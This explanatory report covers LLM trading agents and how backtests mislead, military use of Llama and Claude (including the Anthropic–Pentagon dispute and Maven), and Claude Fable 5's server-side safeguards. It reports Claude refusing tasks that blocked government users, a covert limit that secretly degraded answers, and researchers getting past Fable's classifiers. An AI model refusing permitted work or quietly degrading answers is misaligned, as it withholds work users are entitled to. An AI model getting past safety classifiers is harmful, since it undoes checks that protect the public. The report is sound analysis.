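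Newer models have not reversed the pattern. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang et al., 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment in which 200 agents each managed a simulated $100,000 account for seven trading days. Every agent ran on one of four models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.6, Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. Together the agents gained 0.622%, while SPY, a fund that tracks 500 large US companies, gained 1.859%. Only 35 of the 200 agents beat SPY.

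Seven days is too short to prove that these models lack skill. Nobody can repeat a live test on the same dates either, as *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out, and the same model can trade very differently from one run to the next.

### What remains when the test is fair

A backtest, which replays past prices, can cover whole years and be run many times, but it is easy to get wrong. The most thorough one so far, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), covers 91 runs of six models. Each agent started with a simulated $100,000 and chose among 56 large US companies every five trading days. The test periods were the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026.

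A model may have memorized the market outcomes used to test it. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, whereas always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. A trading profit in those months could therefore come from memorization. Wang ran tests with and without company names and dates, and separately reported results from before and after each model's training cutoff.

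News can also leak future information into a backtest. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so an agent that trades at the 4 p.m. closing price can see news published that evening. Wang tested a simple rule of buying a stock after good company news and betting against it after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade. When trades could start only after publication, at the next morning's opening price, it lost 0.067%.

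The choice of stocks can also inflate the result. Today's large companies are the ones that did well, so a test that simulates trading them in 2020 has picked winners in advance. Wang's 56 stocks, held in equal amounts, returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for SPY. This survivorship bias raises the simulated returns of any agent that buys from the list, even one that chooses badly.

Wang charged the agents realistic trading costs. In 2026, the six models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1% in runs that hid names and dates, while SPY returned 12.1%. In 2022, all six lost less than SPY on average, mainly because they held much of their money in cash. In 2020, they sold during the crash and bought back late. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

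To separate skill from the movement of the market, Wang fitted each run's daily returns to the equation

r − c = α + β₁M + β₂S + β₃G + β₄W + ε.

Here r is the agent's return and c is the return on short-term government debt. M, S, G and W are the returns from favouring the stock market as a whole, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. The β values measure how far the agent favoured each, and ε is the unexplained daily variation. α, or alpha, is the average return left over, which a cheap mix of funds with the same β values would not have earned.

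None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The agents' trades did about as well as trades in random stocks from the same industries on the same days. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) found similar results for Chinese stocks. After the same kind of adjustment, one model had an alpha near zero and the rest had negative alphas.

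Some research has found that language models can predict stock prices. Wang cites a study in which GPT's ratings of headlines published after its training cutoff predicted later price drift, especially for small companies. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports that an agent searching the live web can predict stock returns, and criticises many earlier trading systems for testing on as few as 5 to 20 stocks. Wang's models were small or mid-sized and traded only large, closely watched companies, where an advantage from public news is hardest to find. Wang's results make a profitable agent of this common type unlikely, but they don't rule out one with better data or a less crowded market.

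### Whether the additions pay

Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing enhancement directly. From 13 April to 13 May 2026, they ran the same models in several versions, trading cryptocurrencies and US stocks in live markets with simulated money. The basic agent already had a fixed set of tools for checking prices and trading. The returns over the month were as follows.

| Model | Basic agent | Large tool catalogue | Memory | Role-playing team |
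|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.12% | 7.09% | 1.78% | 3.60% |
| Grok 4.20 | −2.07% | 7.79% | 0.84% | No result |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45% | 5.73% | 1.99% | 5.90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.46% | Discarded | 2.14% | 6.03% |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.83% | 2.55% | 0.33% | 2.44% |

The tools and the team improved most of the results, but every addition worsened Qwen3-Max's. The team also increased the largest fall from a peak for all four models that used it. Each figure comes from a single account over one month. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so many of the differences in the table could be luck.

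Wang's own comparisons used more runs. Removing the agents' news changed their returns by −0.3 points on average, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7. Giving them news about the wrong companies did not clearly hurt returns either. All five models that traded actively favoured stocks with good news, but the news did not help them choose better stocks.

A better model may not improve trading decisions much. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded trading situations with three leading models and found no measurable difference in decision quality. The replay cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7-plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5.

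Simple rules for controlling risk worked better. In their second group, Barton and colleagues found that closing each position automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the result by 0.39% of the position on average, mostly by preventing very large losses. But none of the 16 exit rules they tested was profitable overall. Wang added an instruction to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain, and GPT-5.6 Luna cut the share it held in stocks by 30 percentage points. Additions like these reliably change how much risk an agent takes, but there is little sign that they help it find better trades.

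### A strong incentive and a poor signal

Even a tiny advantage would be valuable. One extra percentage point of return a year on a $100 million fund is worth $1 million, far more than the agents in these tests cost. That helps explain why the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) found 80 studies of complete trading systems.

The same advantage is almost impossible to see. In Wang's tests, a year of daily returns measured alpha with a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points. The error shrinks with the square root of time, so an advantage of a points a year becomes statistically significant after roughly

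(2 × 7.2 / a)² years.

Distinguishing an advantage of three points from chance would take 23 years, and an advantage of one point would take more than 200. A larger portfolio with less random variation would need less time, but models change every few months.

Trading therefore does not benefit from repeated attempts the way programming does. Profit over a few months mostly measures luck, so it is a poor check on an agent's skill, even though it is exact and automatic. Suppose a deployer runs ten agents with no skill for a year and keeps the best one. If their results are independent and as noisy as Wang's, the best agent will on average show an alpha of about 11%, and its expected alpha the next year will be zero. The deployer can easily mistake the first year's result for a successful enhancement and put more money into that agent.

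### When many agents share a model

Regulators worry more about many trading agents doing the same thing than about whether any one of them makes money. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, a Bank of England paper warned that firms using similar models and data could take similar positions and make sell-offs worse, though more personalised strategies might reduce this herding.

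In an experiment by Fayaz and colleagues, all 50 agents running on Opus bought shares in the chipmaker TSM, 46 of them on the first day. Five of the ten Opus agents that had no contact with other agents bought at the same price in the same second. Only two of Grok's ten isolated agents bought TSM, and GPT-6.1 Sol's agents kept most of their money in SPY. Letting agents exchange messages made their portfolios more alike in two of the four model families.

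Barton and colleagues recorded a larger rush among agents trading real money. On 1 March, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. These agents shared a model, but they also had the same software and a choice of only 12 tokens. In the company's later system, agents were 1.75 times as likely to pick the last token shown on a list of rising prices as the next token, which was left off. Agents at two firms with the same model but different software might therefore behave less alike than these agents did.

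The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report of December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The law firm Borden Ladner Gervais notes that these risks include agents acting beyond what the user intended, and that FINRA encourages firms to develop supervision specifically for agents. Firms' existing obligations still apply.

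The Bank of England has gone further. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was waiting to see what happened, and told lawmakers it would test for herding by AI agents. In her June speech, Breeden described joint experiments with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find which features of an agent's design cause herding. She also raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a crash. Reuters called the speech a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough (Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*).

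Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". That is a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose terms depend on human review. A reviewer may catch bad advice to one customer, but cannot see that thousands of other agents are about to place the same order. The developer of a hosted model is better placed to notice, because requests from all its customers pass through its servers. But so far, both companies' rules on finance address harm to individuals rather than to markets.

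## Defence: limits set by licence and by contract

A trading firm that breaks a developer's terms can lose its account, but armed forces have less to fear. A developer can rarely take a foreign army to court, a problem Meta faced with Llama, its family of open-weight models. The developer's own government can put pressure on it in return, as Anthropic experienced with Claude.

### ChatBIT and the Llama licence

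In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), as Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that November. The researchers built ChatBIT on Meta's Llama 2 13B model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. They fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military dialogue records, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, and did not specify exactly how ChatBIT would be used. Fortune (2024) describes it as a tool for processing intelligence and helping with operational decisions.

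EM360Tech's *Chinese researchers used Meta Llama to develop AI model for military use* (2024) relays the claim that ChatBIT beat several models that were nearly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. The claim is hard to interpret because the researchers did not explain how they measured performance. Fortune doubted that the project mattered much, since the Llama model was about a year old and far from the best available.

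Meta replied that it had not authorised the PLA to use Llama. It had no account to close and could not realistically threaten to sue, so the PLA could expect almost no penalty.

The ban did restrain organisations that Meta could sue. Until early November 2024, American defence contractors could download the weights but were bound by the same prohibition. Days after the Reuters report, Meta allowed them and US national-security agencies to use Llama. Fortune pointed out that the contractors could now do roughly what ChatBIT's makers had already done without permission. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, defended the company's open approach by suggesting that China's open models would otherwise become the global standard.

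Scale AI, one of the contractors, announced Defense Llama at the same time. The company had fine-tuned Llama 3 on material including military doctrine and the laws of war, and offered the model only inside controlled government systems. The technique was the same as ChatBIT's, but Scale AI had permission, a newer base model and an American customer.

By 2025 the PLA had less need of an American model. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which does not restrict military use, so a Chinese military buyer could get a stronger model without breaking any licence terms. Reuters reported in October 2025 that PLA tenders from that year named DeepSeek much more often than Alibaba's Qwen models. The tenders show what the PLA wanted to buy, but they don't establish that any supplier delivered a working system.

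Agreements between governments could reach users whom a company's licence does not. But RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from Singapore, argues that international bodies working on AI governance have paid little attention to military uses of open models, especially in Asia.

### What the contract for Claude restricted

Anthropic never released Claude's weights, but its limits on military use were also contractual. The most detailed public account of them is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a 27 August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's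 partners. Anthropic received top-secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic gave these customers much more freedom than ordinary ones. In the commercial version of Claude, software can detect harmful requests as they arrive and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded risk scores. The monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. By January 2026 the usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon system selects and attacks targets by itself.

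Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The developer of a hosted model can normally monitor its customers and close their accounts, but once Claude was running on the government's systems, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. It relied on the customer's good faith almost as much as Meta did with Llama, except that it could decline to supply the next model.

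### From negotiation to exclusion

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted to replace every usage restriction with permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

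Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the California court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but added that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products someone might sabotage or manipulate. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the second implied that the company was essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

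Hegseth then designated Anthropic under two laws, which Anthropic (2026) distinguishes in its appeal brief, and each designation led to its own lawsuit. The dates below come from the California ruling and the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth bans military contractors from any business with the company |
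| 3–4 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk and notifies it |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the February orders and the designation under the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declines to suspend the designation under the second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
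| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The California ruling still protects Anthropic against the wider measures, including Hegseth's ban on contractors doing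 unrelated business with the company.

Neither case could have forced the Pentagon to keep Claude. The California court said from the start that the department was free to choose another supplier, and the department was already doing so. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said in September that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved to other models. Michael also said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster.

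Michael had an obvious interest in presenting the change as a success. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. That comparison is weak evidence about the models, because the official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to email. The Pentagon was no longer bound by Anthropic's restrictions, but its own platform still excluded much of the tooling that makes a model useful.

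### Why the two courts disagreed

Part of the difference lies in the statutes. The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or operation to disrupt or control its function. An American company that insists on its own terms is easier to fit into the second definition than into the first.

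Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, and argues that Congress's own words point to different threats. One of the three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented.

The courts also drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. The government then argued instead that the company might hide a change in a future version. The California court found no support for this claim, and noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it.

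In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority took seriously the fear that Anthropic might build its own views of proper use into Claude. Anthropic openly trains Claude to decline some tasks, and this had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. The judges' concern did not depend on Anthropic being able to switch Claude off remotely.

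The best-documented refusals happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The California court gave them little weight, because the agency had been using the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. But the episode shows why a customer might care about limits that come from training. The Pentagon can know in advance from a contract which uses are forbidden, whereas a refusal may surprise it during urgent work.

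In a second incident, an Anthropic executive commented to a software contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, and Michael took this as a challenge to a permitted use. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. In the D.C. Circuit's view, the incident still left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The California court pointed out that Michael had identified no attempt to stop the operation, and that the record didn't show what the executive's concern was.

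Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the government would still face an unpredictable model, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box". Unpredictability is a good reason to be careful with any large language model, which makes it a weak reason to single out Anthropic. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, so its case against Anthropic depended on whether it could trust the company.

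The government's conduct made that distrust harder to believe. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Officials were also exploring ways to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cybersecurity skills. The California court concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had lawfully excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

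### Who should decide on lawful uses

Neither ruling settles whether a company should restrict what a government may lawfully do with its product. Hegseth's argument was about democratic authority. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but they did not elect Anthropic, which he said wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more practical case for the government. A military needs to know what it can do with a product it depends on, and it can't be sure if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Michael's account of the negotiations gives this argument some support. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their prohibitions, but that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get one. That would be hard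 for a commander to plan around, though Anthropic may have meant it as flexibility.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he prohibited two uses of Claude. He thought it was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also ruled out surveillance, arguing that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a standard.

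The reliability argument is easier to defend. A developer knows a good deal about how its models fail, and suppliers of other equipment also state the conditions for its safe use. The Pentagon could answer that it tests the models itself and can judge the military risk better. The surveillance argument is harder to defend because the public would have to accept a company filling what it sees as a gap in the law. But Anthropic was not trying to prevent the government from buying such a system elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers.

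A contractual restriction comes close to a veto when the customer has only one usable model, and is closer to a decision not to take part when the customer has several. Michael told reporters in September that relying solely on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and the Pentagon now uses several. Using several models addresses most of Hegseth's complaint about a veto without labelling Anthropic a security risk.

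The dispute also shows how little one company's refusal achieves on its own. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later obtained. The Pentagon could switch suppliers easily enough that it had no need to evade Anthropic's contract.

Here the penalties fell on the developer rather than, as usual, on the deployer. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50–100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the decision exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic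 Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A developer deciding whether to limit military use now has to consider that risk.

### Claude inside Maven

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Its forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. Maven combines information from radar, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls ten times what was possible before Maven.

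Three people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that the system had Claude embedded in it and was providing real-time targeting and ranking targets by priority, according to a report carried by The News. Claude remained in Maven because the Pentagon was still in the ban's phase-out period. Michael said in September that all Maven work had moved to other models months earlier.

These reports do not establish what Claude did. The figure of 1,000 targets describes Maven as a whole, which also includes other software, sensors and human analysts. Responsible Statecraft's headline, *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*, gives Claude a larger role than the published evidence supports. Summarising reports for an analyst is a very different contribution to a strike from proposing the target, and no public source distinguishes between such tasks.

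One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike, if any (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026).

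Amodei's ignorance is unsurprising given how the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Palantir builds the software around Claude, so it can shape what information Claude receives and what happens to its answers. Military staff decide whether to act on what Maven shows them. Even a complete record of Claude's answers might not show whether any of them influenced a strike.

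Anthropic prohibited lethal autonomous warfare but not all help with targeting, so the use of Claude in Maven may have complied with the contract if people approved each strike. No public evidence shows a breach. But a thousand targets in 24 hours averages one about every 86 seconds, although many teams would have worked in parallel. An officer who approves a target without time to check the evidence legally makes the decision, but the software does most of the choosing. A developer that sees neither the prompts nor the review process cannot tell how close a customer has come to this.

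### What Anthropic could have tested

Claude's usefulness in Maven is an example of asset gain, since it depended partly on data and systems Anthropic never had. Before release, Anthropic could test how well Claude summarises documents, interprets images and uses tools, but not on the military's classified data or inside the finished Maven system. Anthropic would also have needed correct answers to compare with Claude's, and the true use of a building in Iran may be secret or unknown.

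Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 recent, accurately labelled images of buildings and it misidentifies five, an error rate of 0.5%. In the field, a tenth of the records are out of date, and half of those lead the model to a wrong identification. If the error rate on the other records stays the same, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.45%.

The system now makes almost eleven times as many errors, although the model has not changed. Better tests on current images would not have revealed the problem, because it comes from the customer's records.

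Hardware creates similar difficulties. A model that works well with clear pictures from a commercial camera may do worse with images from a military sensor that an enemy is jamming. A short delay that nobody notices in a chatbot can matter when a target is moving. Testers need the actual equipment and realistic conditions to measure these effects.

These obstacles apply to gains in capability as well as to errors. Access to many secret sources might let a model identify people or sites that it could not find from public data. A developer that had used public tests to judge the model harmless for surveillance would then have underestimated it. Anthropic told the Pentagon of a similar fear, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

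The Pentagon is much better placed to run the tests. According to the California court, the Pentagon and the cloud companies put each new Claude model through security checks and tasks that imitate real work, then compare the results with those of earlier models and with human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this evaluation, and only responds to feedback and requests. Because the company has top-secret clearance, its staff could in principle do more. For example, they could design tests for the Pentagon to run on its own network, and the Pentagon could send back only the scores. This would require the Pentagon's cooperation, and Anthropic still could not see how people use the system once the tests are over.

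## AI research: Claude Fable 5 and limits enforced on the developer's servers

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, or change the model once it was running on government systems. It could do both for most of its commercial customers, and on 9 June 2026 it relied on those abilities to release Claude Fable 5, a kind of model it had previously considered too dangerous for the public. The main limits on Fable 5 operate on Anthropic's servers, not in the model's weights. One of them concerned AI research, and Anthropic at first planned to enforce it without telling the people it affected.

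### One model under two names

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document, describes them as two configurations of one model. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards, was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that defend important software.

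The main difference is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for restricted subjects. The launch announcement listed three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. When a classifier detects one of these in Anthropic's apps, Anthropic sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model at the time, and notifies the user. Businesses that connect their own software to Fable get a refusal by default, with a category that explains it, but they can choose to have another model answer instead.

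Anthropic deliberately set broad limits. It blocked most biology requests because the same skill can be used to develop medicines and weapons. Its models had outperformed specialised software at predicting how a genetic change affects the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and someone could misuse that ability to design a dangerous virus. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. In its cybersecurity tests, which did not include attempts at evasion, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress.

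The average of 5% conceals large differences between kinds of work. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary software repair, Fable scored 80.0% and Mythos 80.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. Mythos scored 88.0%, Fable 84.3% and Opus 82.7%, so the safeguards removed 3.7 points of a 5.3-point lead. If the affected attempts had been typical ones, Fable should have scored about

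0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9.

The actual loss was more than three times what this predicts. Some of the difference may be due to chance. The blocked tasks may also have been the ones where a stronger model helps most, or switching models partway through a task may itself hurt performance. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, pointed out in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Fable cost twice as much as Opus. A deployer with work like Terminal-Bench would have paid double for 1.6 more points.

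### The hidden limit on AI research

The system card also described a fourth limit, on "frontier LLM development". Its examples were building systems for a large language model's initial training, linking many machines for that training, and designing AI chips. Anthropic has since replaced the original text, but the software developer Simon Willison copied it in a blog post (Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small fine-tuned add-on. Anthropic would not tell the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

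The company said it imposed the limit because it feared speeding up other developers whose models would pose similar risks without similar safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but such a ban is less effective against companies willing to break it.

Anthropic explained the secrecy only afterwards, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what gets through, so the developer has to make it robust first, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can target a much narrower set of requests and cause few false alarms. Anthropic chose a hidden safeguard because it wanted to release Fable quickly.

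This reasoning neglects customers who weren't trying to evade the limit, though it is reasonable for those who were. When a service announces each fallback, customers can assume that the remaining answers came from the full model. Under the hidden limit, any poor answer about machine learning might have been deliberately poor, and customers had to trust Anthropic for the 0.03% figure. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics worried about academic benchmarking. They were right, because a researcher testing Fable on training code would have measured the model and the limit together, with no way to separate them.

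Early prototypes of the technique made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, which Anthropic treated as a possible sign of distress. It found no increase in these failures in the version it launched.

Researchers attacked the plan within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Lambert calling it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the plan strengthened the claim that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people working on cancer and Alzheimer's disease would lose help. His complaint fits the openly announced biology classifier better than the hidden limit, which concerned building large language models.

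Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, challenged the safety argument itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would still advance while other researchers fell further behind. The system card gives this objection some support. It reports that Mythos 5 remained well below the company's human engineers and had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's AI progress. If the model had such a modest effect at Anthropic, it might not speed up rivals dangerously either. Anthropic could answer that a weaker developer has more to learn from the model. But the limit depended on what a customer asked for, so it would have applied to careful developers as well as careless ones.

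Lambert asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology. To him, the secrecy suggested that the company was protecting its lead. A developer worried about safety and one worried about competition would both want this limit, so its existence is poor evidence of Anthropic's motive.

Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible. According to the system card's changelog for 11 June, flagged requests now fall back to an Opus model, as they do for the other restricted subjects. The restriction on AI development stayed in force. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it altogether, and Lambert praised the quick correction but said it did not fully restore trust. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms, which followed from its argument for secrecy. The 0.03% estimate was for the hidden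 version and is a poor guide to how often the visible one takes effect.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the episode exposed a gap in what AI companies promise. Companies publish descriptions of how they train a model to behave, but they can still alter that behaviour when they serve the model. Forethought wants developers to take guarantees about serving as seriously as those descriptions. A fallback notice is only a partial guarantee, because customers cannot check whether the company has made other changes without announcing them.

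### Five months of revisions

Fable became unavailable two days after the reversal. The US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

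Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could write the demonstration. Anthropic says its classifiers had blocked the affected requests only as a precaution. It calls such probably harmless requests a safety margin, which it had made larger for Fable than for any earlier release. The company still trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often in routine coding. Fable returned on 1 July.

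Anthropic later relaxed several limits. In August it changed the biology safeguards, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September release announcement, says the new model is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and that users of the company's coding tool should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Not every limit loosened over time, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the company kept a wider safety margin than it used for Opus 5, a less capable model, because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the arrangements in November.

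| Subject | Fable 5 at launch | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive work and much defensive work fell back to Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 may find vulnerabilities in source code; writing exploits and penetration testing still fall back |
| Biology and chemistry | Most requests fell back to Opus 4.8 | Far fewer fallbacks on health and educational questions; for Fable 5.2, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 |
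| Distillation | Flagged requests fell back to Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 adds technical restrictions, starting with new business accounts |
| Frontier AI development | Hidden weakening of answers, replaced within two days by visible fallback | Not mentioned in the Fable 5.1 announcement or on the Fable 5.2 product page |

The missing information on AI development does not prove that Anthropic dropped the limit. But the company advertises Fable 5.2 for running and improving machine-learning experiments, so any remaining limit must allow a good deal of AI research.

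### What control of the servers costs

Anthropic could make these changes because customers never held the weights. It repaired a safeguard for every user at once, and it could sell the same model with different limits to different customers. A developer that has published its weights can do neither. Anthropic also requires 30 days of data retention by default for models of this class, which helps it notice an attack spread across many requests that look harmless one by one.

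These limits depend on keeping the weights secret, because the weights contain all of Mythos's capabilities. The first system card says that a highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think such attackers were making this a priority.

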